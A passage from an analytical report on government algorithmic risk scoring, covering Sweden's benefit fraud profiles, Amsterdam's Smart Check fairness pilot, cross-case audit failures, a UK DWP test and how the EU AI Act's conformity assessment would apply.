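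The timing suggests that IMY's inquiry at least hastened the decision, though the agency may already have been planning the change. In a report to the government that May, Försäkringskassan (2025) had described risk profiles as an effective tool against benefit crime and mentioned no plan to withdraw one.

### The position in 2026

IMY's case covered only temporary parental benefit. The agency's May 2025 report shows that it used risk profiles for other benefits too, mostly to check after payment that people were still entitled to the money. It used machine learning "to a limited extent" to develop such profiles.

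In April 2026, the Swedish National Audit Office returned to the subject with *Ethnic discrimination*, which examined seven government agencies, including the Social Insurance Agency. It found that the agencies were well prepared to handle complaints but poor at looking for discrimination themselves, so they lacked the information to judge whether their precautions were adequate. Complaints are an especially unreliable safeguard against biased risk scores because people seldom know they have been scored. No complaint about ethnic discrimination in these agencies' decisions had led to consequences for the agencies.

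The agencies told the auditors that they were unsure how to look for discrimination without breaking data protection rules. But ISF had done this for temporary parental benefit eight years earlier, using a random sample and grouped data. The Audit Office recommended that all seven agencies examine the risks periodically. The Swedish government agreed that discrimination could go undetected, instructed the Equality Ombudsman to support the agencies' work, and then declared the audit report closed.

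A government inquiry has proposed that the Social Insurance Agency expand its use of data to counter errors and fraud. Sweden's human rights institute (Institutet för mänskliga rättigheter) welcomed the proposal in its *Remissvar över betänkandet Ett datalyft mot fel, fusk och frånvaro*, but warned that using data and AI in this way could lead to opaque decisions and discriminatory results.

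## Amsterdam's Smart Check, a fraud model tested for fairness and then dropped

In January 2023 Lighthouse Reports asked the city of Amsterdam for the code and documents behind Smart Check (Slimme Check in Dutch), a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. Amsterdam sent the material at once, whereas the Swedish agency had refused nearly every similar request. City staff had tested the model for bias, corrected it and believed it was fair. They were about to try it on real applicants, and the city dropped it after that trial.

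### What the model was meant to replace

Caseworkers in Amsterdam read every welfare application and pass suspicious ones to the enforcement department. Its investigators can demand bank records, summon applicants or visit their homes unannounced, and payments may be delayed during the investigation. Investigators find nothing wrong in more than half of these cases, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw*.

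The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworker's first selection. It wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of them. The city projected that the model would spare up to 125 residents from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

The model was an "explainable boosting machine", which learns a separate contribution for each characteristic and adds them up, so staff can see what raised or lowered a score. Smart Check used 15 characteristics, including earlier benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file. The team left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. An application that scored above 0.56 went to enforcement, where one official checked whether it needed investigating and another investigated it. A third official, in the income department, made the final decision.

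The team trained Smart Check on 3,400 past investigations, so the model, like the Dutch childcare one, learned from officials' earlier judgements. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the technical account of the journalists' tests, notes that the city admitted its label "investigation-worthy" was open to interpretation.

### Approval from the experts, objections from recipients

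Before the pilot, the city assessed how the model would affect privacy and human rights. It also consulted its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte, and all three approved the project.

City staff presented the plan in autumn 2021 to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 members that included benefit recipients and people from interest groups. The council remained unconvinced after two further meetings, and in March 2022 it advised the city to stop. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, the council considered it discriminatory to treat year of birth as a risk factor and objected to using algorithms on citizens' data without democratic control. It also argued that processing everybody's personal data was disproportionate because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent.

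The team removed age and some other variables but carried on with the project. The platform's account calls citizen participation "crucial" to the project's development. That is true of the choice of variables, but the council's advice on whether to build the model at all had no visible effect for twenty months.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the council would ever have agreed, because its members feared another scandal so much. Such reluctance also exists outside Amsterdam. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* describes a study of benefit recipients in which a hypothetical right of appeal raised their trust in AI only slightly and did not change their basic rejection of it.

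### The first bias test

In May 2022 the city tested the model on applications from the previous year. Staff re-examined the applications it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The city measured fairness by comparing the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged. It chose this measure to spread the burden of pointless investigations evenly.

Lighthouse gives these figures for the original model:

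| | Dutch nationality | No Dutch nationality |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

By the city's measure, in the second row, applicants without Dutch nationality were about 30 per cent more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch applicants. Applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one, and men were 14 per cent more likely than women. The third row shows the opposite pattern for Dutch nationality, because flags on Dutch applicants were wrong more often than flags on other applicants.

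The city had to choose between such measures largely on its own. TU Eindhoven's *Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026) observed that lawyers and data scientists still often could not tell how far the statistical methods overlapped with the legal test for discrimination.

### How reweighting works

The team knew that the city would cancel the project if it could not correct the bias. It used reweighting, a technique that makes some past cases count for more than others during training. In the standard version, each case gets the following weight:

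weight = number of such cases expected if group and verdict were unrelated / actual number of such cases

Suppose the training data contains 1,000 applicants with a Western nationality and 1,000 with a non-Western one, and officials found 400 of the first group and 600 of the second worth investigating.

| Past cases | Actual number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, investigation-worthy | 400 | 1.25 | 500 |
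| Western, not investigation-worthy | 600 | 0.83 | 500 |
| Non-Western, investigation-worthy | 600 | 0.83 | 500 |
| Non-Western, not investigation-worthy | 400 | 1.25 | 500 |

In the weighted data, both groups are equally likely to be investigation-worthy. A characteristic that only reveals where someone comes from no longer helps the model predict the verdict, so the model is less likely to rely on it. The technique does not check whether any of the 600 verdicts was wrong.

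Reweighting gave applicants with Western and non-Western nationalities almost the same share of wrongful flags on the test data, and the model was 20 per cent more accurate than the caseworkers in internal tests. But the team had corrected only for nationality, and men were still more likely to be wrongly flagged than women. The gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not examined, grew wider. So did the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were wrong. Some trade-off of this kind is unavoidable when a larger share of one group's applications needs investigating.

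### The pilot

The live pilot covered nearly 1,600 applications in 2023, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation. The pilot ran from April to August according to Openresearch.amsterdam, but from June to August according to Lighthouse.

The bias came back in the opposite direction, with women now 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse also found that the model mostly led to more investigations, and that an investigation was hardly more likely to find a problem than under the old method.

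The city's own evaluation was more favourable. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, the model appeared to do better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, and the bias analysis was inconclusive. The two accounts contradict each other on false positives, because more investigations with the same success rate must mean more wrongful ones. Lighthouse's account is better documented, since it published the group totals behind it. But the city produced those totals by running Lighthouse's tests on its own data, and it could not fully reproduce some of its earlier results.

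"Inconclusive" may be a fair description of the pilot's results on bias. Suppose the 1,600 applicants were half men and half women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women. That is 22 per cent more women than men, but a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in seven even if the model were equally likely to wrongly flag men and women. A longer pilot could have shown whether the model was biased, but it would have meant investigating more people who had done nothing wrong.

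The pilot also had a more basic weakness. According to Lighthouse, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' selection, so the city could not compare the two on the same applications. It could have done so by having caseworkers make their own selection from those files without seeing the scores.

### Why a model can pass on old data and fail on new applicants

The team took Smart Check's training data from files that somebody had already thought worth investigating, so more than half of the cases in it were investigation-worthy. Caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of cases.

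This difference alone can spoil a good result. Take a model that catches 80 per cent of the applications with a problem and wrongly flags 20 per cent of the rest:

| | Past investigations | New applications |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| With a problem | 500 | 70 |
| Rightly flagged | 400 | 56 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 186 |
| Share of flags that are right | 80% | 23% |

The model distinguishes the two kinds of application equally well in both columns. It does worse in the second because that column has many more sound applications to misclassify.

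The threshold has the same flaw. In training data where half the cases have a problem, a well-calibrated score of 0.56 means a 56 per cent chance that a case has a problem. If only 7 per cent of new applications have a problem and nothing else has changed, the same score means a chance of about 9 per cent. Lighthouse concluded that the city had set the threshold too low for the pilot and could easily have fixed this by raising it.

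The reversed bias is harder to explain. Reweighting had made the model less likely to flag people with non-Western nationalities, and that correction may have been too strong for a new set of applicants. It cannot directly explain the result for women, since the team had not reweighted by sex. Chance may have contributed, or the applicants may have changed. The people who decided whether a flag was wrong may also have applied the vague label differently from their predecessors.

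### Whether the safeguards worked

Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot in late November 2023. On one view, this is how testing should end. The city tried the model on a limited number of people, measured who was wrongly flagged, and dropped the model because it was not satisfied with the results. The agencies behind the Dutch childcare model and the student grant checks used theirs for years before anyone measured who was wrongly flagged.

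The credit for stopping Smart Check belongs mainly to the pilot and the alderman. The impact assessments, the outside review and the first round of bias tests had all let the project continue. The alderman stopped it because the city could not rule out unwanted discrimination with certainty, but no statistical test can provide that certainty. De Koning and others on the team wanted about another year to improve the model, and a more enthusiastic alderman could have agreed on the same figures.

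The city had not yet decided how much certainty to require. Its audit office had just recommended that the executive discuss this with the elected council. The executive replied on 10 October in Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023). It promised proposals for the first half of 2024 and agreed that high-risk algorithms should need its approval. Council members had learned of Smart Check only in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to start.

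### The objection to scoring applicants at all

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, thought the project was a bad idea however well the team carried it out. He pointed out that equal treatment of migrants as a whole does not guarantee equal treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in a particular district. A pilot of 1,600 applicants would have revealed only very large biases in such subgroups, because dividing the applicants by sex, nationality, parenthood and three age bands gives 24 groups averaging 67 people each.

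That argument is about measurement, so more data would weaken it. De Zwart also questions whether a government may use other people's past behaviour to judge what a particular citizen will do, an objection that would apply even if the test were perfect. He would rather the city built an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied.

Defenders of the model could reply that caseworkers already looked at every application with suspicion and also judged applicants by their experience with other people. That partly answers the claim that scoring introduces suspicion where there was none. It is a weaker answer to Henk Kroon, who assists welfare recipients and feared that officials would hide behind the system and that its mistakes would be harder to correct.

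Dutch lawyers also disagree about whether an agency may score people this way without a specific law. *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering op basis van de AVG* (Çapkurt, 2025) describes two conflicting opinions from 2024. The government's law firm advised that using profiling to select people for extra checks probably falls under the GDPR's ban on decisions based solely on automated processing. The data protection authority thought the ban did not apply if agencies met five conditions, including meaningful human involvement and regular tests for discrimination. The government followed the authority's advice. Çapkurt, who is vice-chair of the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission, considers that advice questionable and argues that human rights law imposes further requirements.

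### The caseworkers' own bias

While developing the model, the city also measured whom its caseworkers had wrongly flagged. Few agencies do this before they introduce an algorithm. The caseworkers were biased too, against women and people with Dutch nationality. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, finds the decision to stop uncomfortable because it meant returning to a process with known biases. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asks why people hold AI to a higher standard than officials, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically.

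Their point is a good reason to address the caseworkers' bias but a poor reason to have kept Smart Check, which in the pilot was biased against the same two groups and mostly led to more investigations. The first version might have been a harder case, since it would have replaced a bias against Dutch women with one against foreign men. To learn which selection is fairer, a city needs to have the model and the caseworkers choose from the same applications, then investigate a random sample of those that neither chose.

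### The cost and what followed

The city estimated it had spent about €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 for Deloitte, but warned that the work of its own staff was hard to count. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green council member, recalled discussing with a colleague whether the money could have paid for more staff to contact residents in person. On 17 April 2024 the council agreed to end the project for good, and caseworkers kept selecting applications as before. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, said in 2025 that Amsterdam would not use AI to evaluate applicants again.

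The city abolished the Participation Council, which had opposed Smart Check, soon after dropping the model. Gemeente Amsterdam's *intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024) records that the executive proposed the abolition on 12 December 2023. The timing is not evidence that the two decisions were connected. The city's later rules for a new advisory council exclude former members of the old one (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2025).

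The government's national Algorithm Register lists Smart Check as out of use. Its entry, *Researchworthiness*, still describes the model as fairer than the existing process and better than staff at choosing cases, and doesn't mention the pilot's results. The city has also promised a report on human bias in its welfare decisions, but by June 2025 it had postponed the report several times.

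## Which harms the checks missed, case by case

The times in this table run from when an agency first used the system on real people to when somebody established the harm in the fourth column.

| System | Main check | Question the check asked | Harm it did not ask about | Who found the harm | Years from launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch childcare benefits | Appeals to the highest administrative court, until 2019 | Does the law require full repayment? | Discrimination in the choice of parents to review | Data protection authority | 7 |
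| Robodebt | Ombudsman's 2017 inquiry | Did the agency treat people fairly and calculate correctly from the data it had? | Debts that the law did not allow | A tribunal member, then the Federal Court | 2, then 4 |
| England's exam grades | Ofqual's back-test and equality analyses | Does the model reproduce past results without bias against groups? | Wrong grades for individual pupils | Pupils, on results day | 0 |
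| Jobseeker penalties | Software tests before each release | Does the code follow the department's rules? | Cancellations that ignored the amended law | Lawyers advising on another matter | 5 |
| Dutch student grants | The agency's own review in 2019 | Does the score discriminate directly? | Indirect discrimination | Journalists | 11 |
| Swedish fraud scoring | The agency's own fairness test | Is any group's share of selections far out of line? | How often the model wrongly flagged each group | An inspectorate (unequal treatment), then journalists (wrong flags) | 5, then 11 |
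| Amsterdam's Smart Check | Bias test on old applications | Are wrong flags on past applicants spread evenly? | Bias among new applicants | The city, in its pilot | Under 1 |

Two rows need a qualification. Outsiders know that the 2017 model would have passed the first two steps of the Swedish agency's fairness test, but not which models the agency tested. The fault in the jobseeker system began with the change in the law, only 17 months before the lawyers noticed it.

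Only Amsterdam found the harm with a test it had set up for that purpose. Elsewhere, the delay seems to have depended mostly on whether anyone could see many results side by side. English pupils all got their grades on the same morning and could compare them with their teachers' assessments. Dutch students received home visits separately, and no outsider saw the pattern until journalists asked the students' lawyers about their clients.

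### Checks that took the law for granted

Robodebt and the jobseeker penalties are the clearest examples of later checks failing to examine a scheme's legal premise. In 2014, lawyers correctly doubted that income averaging was lawful, but neither the Cabinet paper nor the Ombudsman's published report addressed this. In the jobseeker case, each department thought somebody else had considered what the amendment meant.

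The childcare and Amsterdam cases do not fit this pattern. In the childcare case, judges repeatedly examined the all-or-nothing rule and upheld it for years before they changed their minds. Amsterdam consulted its data protection officer and an outside commission before the pilot.

A law written to authorize an algorithm may not be enough to make its use lawful. The Dutch government had a statutory basis for SyRI (System Risk Indication), which it used to identify possible welfare fraud. The District Court of The Hague still found SyRI unlawful in 2020 under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, as Galdón-Clavell notes in *Applied and Filtered* (2026). The ruling weakens the assurance Sweden's social insurance minister gave in 2025, when she pointed out that parliament had given the agency an explicit legal basis for its checks. The Convention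 also applies in Sweden, and a court can consider whether the law itself goes too far.

### Averages that looked fair

Ofqual's analyses are the best example of group averages hiding errors for individuals. In Sweden, the share of flags that were correct didn't show how many innocent people of foreign background the model selected. Amsterdam evened out wrongful flags across nationalities, but the gap between parents and other applicants grew.

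In the Dutch childcare and student grant cases, a simple comparison of groups would have exposed the discrimination, but for years nobody made one. Comparing groups would not have helped with Robodebt, because averaging income was an unlawful basis for any claimant's debt.

The largest piece of outside evidence on this comes from Barcelona Activa, the city's economic development agency, which matches jobseekers with vacancies. Its staff turn an employer's requirements into search terms, run the search on the commercial platform TalentClue, and choose a shortlist from the results. Galdón-Clavell examined about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairings from 2017 to 2022 and followed them through seven stages, from the employer's request to the handover of the shortlist.

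Women made up 51.5 per cent of registered candidates and 49.8 per cent of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. An auditor who stopped there would have reported a fair system. The shortlisting rates for different kinds of job look less reassuring:

| Type of vacancy | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Women's rate ÷ men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary under €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
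| Salary €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Salary over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

Two of the ratios fall below 0.80, the American rule of thumb that PwC also used for the Dutch student grants. Women were at a disadvantage mainly in the better-paid and full-time jobs. In 15 of 20 sectors, the agency matched women with lower-paid vacancies than it did men. The gap in shortlisting was widest at ages 46 to 55, and the data contained no candidates over 55, although people over 55 make up 15.6 per cent of the city's workforce.

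These figures show that outcomes differed, but not why. The data didn't cover qualifications or experience, and nobody had recorded the search terms, so the platform, the staff or the mix of candidates could each have caused the differences. Data cleaning might even explain the absence of over-55s. One person can also appear in many pairings, which probably makes the results look more statistically significant than they are.

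The audit supports testing a whole process, because a test of TalentClue's software alone would have left out the choices staff made before and after the search. The Dutch student grants case also supports this, because officials' manual selection widened the gap that the risk score had created.

### Who chose the question

Agencies narrowed what the checks examined in at least three of the cases. Human Services negotiated PwC's scope until it no longer covered the accuracy of Robodebt's debts. DUO commissioned a government audit about data protection, and the Swedish agency wrote its own definition of equal treatment after an inspectorate using a different one had found against it.

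There is much less evidence of concealment. Robodebt is the only case in which investigators established that a reviewing body was deliberately deceived. The Swedish agency kept its data from journalists, but the inspectorate had already obtained what it needed. Amsterdam handed over its code on request. Ofqual published an unusually full account of its model, but too late for anyone to act on it before results day. In the jobseeker case, DEWR gave Deloitte a broad scope that included the law, though DEWR already knew about the unlawful cancellations by then.

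Independent auditors face similar limits. Galdón-Clavell's funding terms restricted the Barcelona audit to bias and fairness, so she did not assess privacy or governance, which she had also identified as possible risks. TalentClue would not disclose how it matched and ranked candidates, even to the agency that used it.

### After the flag

In the childcare case, the checks on the risk model did not cover the rule that turned a small gap in the paperwork into a demand to repay a whole year's benefit. The Swedish agency denied that being selected for investigation was a disadvantage at all. Robodebt fits this pattern poorly because the Ombudsman did examine the letters, the telephone line and the demands for old payslips. Amsterdam is a counterexample because it chose its measure of fairness to spread the burden of pointless investigations. In the exam grade and jobseeker penalty cases, the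 software's output was itself the grade or the cancellation, so there was no separate flag.

Once an agency had acted, the person affected often had to prove the agency wrong. A missing document counted against parents in the Netherlands and benefit recipients in Australia. English pupils would have had an even harder task, because the planned appeals did not let them argue that they deserved a better grade. This was less true in Sweden and Amsterdam, where an official had to investigate before refusing anyone money.

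In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) tried to measure how much access to evidence matters. He collected 168 legal challenges to algorithmic decisions in 19 countries and recorded whether the challengers had obtained any of the system's data, outputs or logic. Among the cases that had ended, challengers with some access won 101 of 109, and those without any won 1 of 11.

Stewart himself says this striking difference is almost certainly due to selection effects, because lawyers pursue cases in which they can get evidence. His coding adds to the problem. In borderline cases, he counted challengers as having partial access if they could make a specific, testable claim about the system, and people who can do that already have a better case. In addition, 17 of the 28 cases without access were still running. The figures are consistent with the Australian experience, but they don't show that more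 access would have changed the results.

He proposes a right to rerun a system with altered inputs, without seeing its code. This would have worked well for the jobseeker penalties. A claimant could have added that she came in on the afternoon of her missed appointment, and seen that the software still cancelled her payment. A Dutch student living 7 km from his parents could have changed only his type of course, from basic vocational to university, and seen his score fall from 78 to 52. But he would not have learned that the score tracked migration background, because only comparing many students could reveal that.

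### Approvals that went out of date

The jobseeker penalties became unlawful because the law changed, and Smart Check's bias reversed when the city moved from old files to new applicants. The service kept re-estimating the Dutch childcare model's weights from new examples, so even a sound review in 2013 would have revealed little about the version in use in 2018. Robodebt's method was unlawful from the start, so repeating the same review every year would not have helped unless the reviewer had asked a different question. Repeat reviews could not have helped with Ofqual's model either, because it ran only once.

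In Barcelona, the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates shrank from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, although Galdón-Clavell found no record of a deliberate correction. The gap narrowed partly because the overall shortlisting rate halved, from about 18 to 9 per cent, but it also fell relative to that rate, from over a third to about a seventh. Auditors in 2017 and 2022 could therefore have correctly reached opposite conclusions about the same agency. Galdón-Clavell uses this to argue for continuous monitoring. Her firm, Eticas, carries out such audits and so has an interest in that conclusion, but the jobseeker case also supports it.

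### Findings that nobody had to obey

Some reviewers reached the right conclusion but had no power to make the agency act. Each tribunal ruling against Robodebt cancelled only one debt. The Swedish agency rejected the inspectorate's finding in 2018 and carried on after its own data protection officer warned it in 2020. Amsterdam's Participation Council advised against Smart Check well before the pilot. In the student grants and exam grades cases, by contrast, there was no outside finding until shortly before the agencies backed down.

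*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) studied 43 disputes over AI systems, including the English grades, and sorted the institutions' responses into six types. These include denying responsibility, playing down the harm, defending the algorithm, avoiding scrutiny, and making tactical concessions. The Swedish agency used at least three of these. Human Services appears to have made a tactical concession when it recalculated Madeleine Masterton's Robodebt as zero, which left the Federal Court with nothing to decide.

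Pi and colleagues found that the success of a challenge depended partly on whether the harm was tangible, how visible the protest was and whether the institution had an alternative. This helps explain why English pupils won in four days. They could all see their lost grades, they protested together, and the teachers' grades were ready to use. Most Swedish parents, by contrast, did not know that an algorithm had scored them. The study cannot show how often challengers win, because the researchers chose well-documented disputes.

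### Nine Dutch algorithms and three passes

The seven cases concern systems that went wrong or that a government abandoned. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit tested nine systems that were still in use, ranging from a tool that checks passport photos to the police's crime prediction system. Its report, *Algoritmes getoetst* (Algemene Rekenkamer, 2022), concluded that six of the nine did not meet its criteria.

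All three that passed were technically simple. One matches speeding cars to their owners' addresses, one helps assess whether people are medically fit to drive, and one sends municipalities signals for checking welfare payments. Of the six that failed, three did so mainly because of weak IT controls, such as unclear rules about who could change the software. The other three had failings in several areas. The agency responsible for passport photos had outsourced its tool without clear agreements about the algorithm, and could no longer check whether it worked properly.

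Seven of the nine algorithms had a data protection impact assessment, but most of the organisations did not check for bias. The Court therefore could not rule out that some of the algorithms systematically disadvantaged certain groups. DUO was in a similar position before 2023, when it had looked for direct discrimination but had no figures on who received its visits.

The Court graded twelve elements, including the division of responsibilities, monitoring, bias, privacy and backups. A municipality acts on a signal about a welfare recipient in a later step. The algorithm could still have met the criteria even if a rule as harsh as the one in the childcare case applied at that step, unless somebody had raised the problem in a risk assessment.

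The Court had also selected the childcare risk model, but left it out because the service had stopped using it. The Court noted that checking claims without the model takes more staff.

### Whether a better check would have made a difference

One objection is that the failures were political. Ministers wanted savings or firm action on fraud, officials knew what was expected of them, and a better audit would have been ignored like other unwelcome documents. Robodebt supports this view most strongly, because lawyers gave correct advice before the scheme began and officials worked around it. Sweden supports it too, at least after 2018.

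This explanation fits the jobseeker cancellations poorly, because no evidence suggests that anybody at DEWR wanted to defy the amended law, and a single test case would have exposed the mismatch. It also fits DUO poorly, because the agency stopped using its score soon after journalists published their figures. After seeing the pilot's results, Amsterdam's alderman ended a project on which the city had spent about €500,000.

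Political will depends partly on what officials can safely ignore. The Australian government gave up averaging only when it faced a public court case that it expected to lose. An earlier published ruling from a higher court would probably have shortened Robodebt. The objection is right that more reports of the same kind would have done little there, but a different kind of check might have worked.

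### What a list of scandals cannot show

The other objection is that anybody who studies only scandals will find that the checks failed. Seven failures would be a rate of 35 per cent if governments had cleared 20 comparable systems, but 0.035 per cent if they had cleared 20,000. Nobody knows how many they cleared, and in 2021 most Dutch ministries could not list their own algorithms. Successful checks are also hard to find, because a plan that a lawyer stops at the first meeting does not become news.

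This objection is correct, and the wider evidence does not resolve it. The Netherlands Court of Audit chose algorithms it thought were at high risk of misuse, and it warned against generalising from its finding that three of the nine passed. Figures that suggest a high pass rate are no more reliable. New York City requires annual bias audits of automated hiring tools, but Galdón-Clavell cites research in which only 5 per cent of the 391 employers studied had published one. Of the published audits, 96 per cent reported passing ratios, but employers with bad results may have been less likely to publish.

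The count of known failures is probably too low as well. Discrimination in the student grant checks went unnoticed outside DUO for 11 years, so some systems may look sound today only because no journalist or inspectorate has asked for the data. To estimate how reliable the checks are, researchers would have to take a random sample of systems when they are approved and follow all of them for several years. The seven cases can show people who design checks how one fails, but they are not evidence that most checks fail.

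### The British test of claim selection

IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported on 19 November that the United Kingdom's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) was testing an AI model to choose which Universal Credit claims to review. Universal Credit is the country's main working-age benefit. Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* explains that the reviews check whether claimants are getting the right amount, and can uncover underpayments as well as overpayments and fraud. DWP said that staff would make all the decisions. Researchers warned that the model might disadvantage some claimants.

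In October, a member of parliament had asked DWP how many claims AI had referred for investigation since 2023, how many of those referrals had proved right, and what the rates were for each protected characteristic. DWP replied, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that it did not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". It gave no figures and listed its other measures against fraud and error, including these reviews.

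The reply and the November report can both be true, because a model that selects claims for an accuracy review does not refer them "directly" for fraud investigation, even if some reviews later lead to one. But the reply did not give the MP the numbers needed to judge whether the selection is fair. The Swedish and Dutch agencies had also relied on the distinction between selecting a claim and deciding it.

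At an earlier hearing, DWP admitted to MPs that the AI it was developing for these reviews, which used details of past cases, was biased and still at an early stage of learning, according to Tech Monitor's *DWP fraud and error AI is still in its infancy*. DWP may have corrected or replaced that model since.

A review can also harm people before anyone reaches a decision. Jamie Thunder of the anti-poverty charity Z2K told the Big Issue that the review team sometimes suspended people's Universal Credit for months. Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026) describes a 64-year-old woman in Bristol. DWP began three reviews of her claim between August 2024 and November 2026, although her doctor had warned the department that she was a suicide risk. Nothing indicates that AI selected her. The first review ended in a demand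 for nearly £2,000, so it would presumably count as a success in a simple tally of results, but a complaints body later found that DWP had given her wrong advice about her service charges.

DWP could calculate the rates the MP asked for if it also reviewed a random sample of claims and recorded claimants' protected characteristics for both groups. To measure the harm Thunder describes, it would also need to record how many people it left without money during a review, and for how long.

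## How the EU AI Act's conformity assessment would have handled these systems

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, after agencies had built all seven systems. From December 2027, the Act will require an agency to complete a conformity assessment before it starts using an AI system to decide on benefits or mark exams. Australia and England are outside the EU, so the comparison is hypothetical for their systems. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, and *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the current wording.

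### Which software counts as AI

Article 3 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. The word "infers" is important because almost any program turns inputs into outputs. Recital 12, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, excludes systems that automatically carry out rules written solely by people.

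Officials wrote every rule in Robodebt, from the division by 26 to the ten per cent fee. They also wrote the rules in the system for cancelling jobseekers' payments. Because people wrote these rules, an agency in an EU country could probably introduce either system without a conformity assessment.

It is less clear whether the exam formula meets the Act's definition of an AI system. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines on the definition exclude some very simple predictions, such as using a past average as the forecast. Ofqual's formula did roughly that with a school's past results. But it adjusted them using a national relationship between GCSE and A-level grades, which came from data, and a court might regard that as inference.

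It is also uncertain whether DUO's risk score for students counts as AI, because staff chose the criteria themselves but used data to set the weights. The case for calling it AI is stronger if they left more of the weighting to software.

The Dutch childcare model re-estimated its weights every month from past cases, so it fits the definition well. A reluctant agency could still argue that the guidelines exclude the model. They exclude some tools that speed up or approximate established mathematical methods, and they list logistic regression, which the model used, among those methods. The argument would probably fail, because a model that learns from past cases whom to investigate does more than speed up a calculation.

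The Act therefore leaves out the system that took money from the most people. One defence is that legislators wrote it for problems specific to AI. The preamble to the amending regulation, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026), lists bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy and lack of transparency among these problems. On this view, administrative law should deal with unlawful arithmetic. That division is reasonable, but in Australia it took four years to stop the unlawful calculations through administrative law.

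### Which AI systems are high-risk

The conformity assessment applies only to high-risk systems. Annex III of the Act lists systems with sensitive uses, including those that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. It also lists systems that evaluate learning outcomes. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, gives exam scoring as an example.

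The childcare, Swedish and Amsterdam models all selected claims for officials to examine. Their owners could argue that selecting a claim is not the same as evaluating eligibility. The Act probably covers such models, because the agency uses them to find benefits it can refuse, reduce or reclaim, but the text is not clear on this. In DUO's case, it is also unclear whether the extra grant for living away from home is an "essential" benefit.

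A provider can also decide that a system on the list is not high-risk, for instance because it only performs a preparatory task. Article 6 rules out this exemption for any system that profiles people, meaning that it automatically evaluates personal characteristics or behaviour. All three fraud models profiled people, so they would not have qualified, even though choosing files for review sounds like a preparatory task.

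An agency that uses the exemption must write down its reasons and register the system. It has neither duty if it concludes that its software is not AI or that Annex III does not mention the software's use, so outsiders may never learn that it made that decision.

The Act also bans some uses outright, including predicting solely from profiling that a person will commit a crime. The Swedish agency sent the highest-scoring parents to the department that handles suspected crime, and it was still using the model when the ban took effect in February 2025. The agency could have argued that the ban did not apply because the model looked for mistakes as well as fraud. IMY's inquiry was about data protection law, so it would not have settled whether the ban applied.

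### The procedure, step by step

Suppose a tax service today built a model to rank childcare claims. The tax service would be both the provider and the deployer, the Act's term for whoever uses a system, even if a consultancy supplied the programmers. Its duties would be as follows:

1. **Manage the risks.** The service identifies foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduces them and tests the model against measures and thresholds that it has set in advance.
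2. **Examine the data.** It checks whether the training and test data are relevant and sufficiently representative, and looks for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination.
3. **Document the system.** It records the model's logic, the reasons for its main design choices, the test results and any potentially discriminatory effects.
4. **Provide for human oversight.** It designs the system so that the staff who oversee it can understand its limits, interpret its output and override it.
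5. **Assess conformity.** It checks its quality management system, its documentation and its development process against the Act.
6. **Declare conformity.** It signs a declaration, which must also state that the system complies with the GDPR, and adds the CE marking that appears on toys and appliances.
7. **Assess the effect on fundamental rights.** As deployer, it describes who might be harmed and how, and what it will do about it. It sends the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act.
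8. **Register.** It enters the model in an EU database, with a short description of the data and logic and a summary of its impact assessments.
9. **Monitor.** It collects evidence from the model's use, corrects faults and reports serious incidents, which include breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights.

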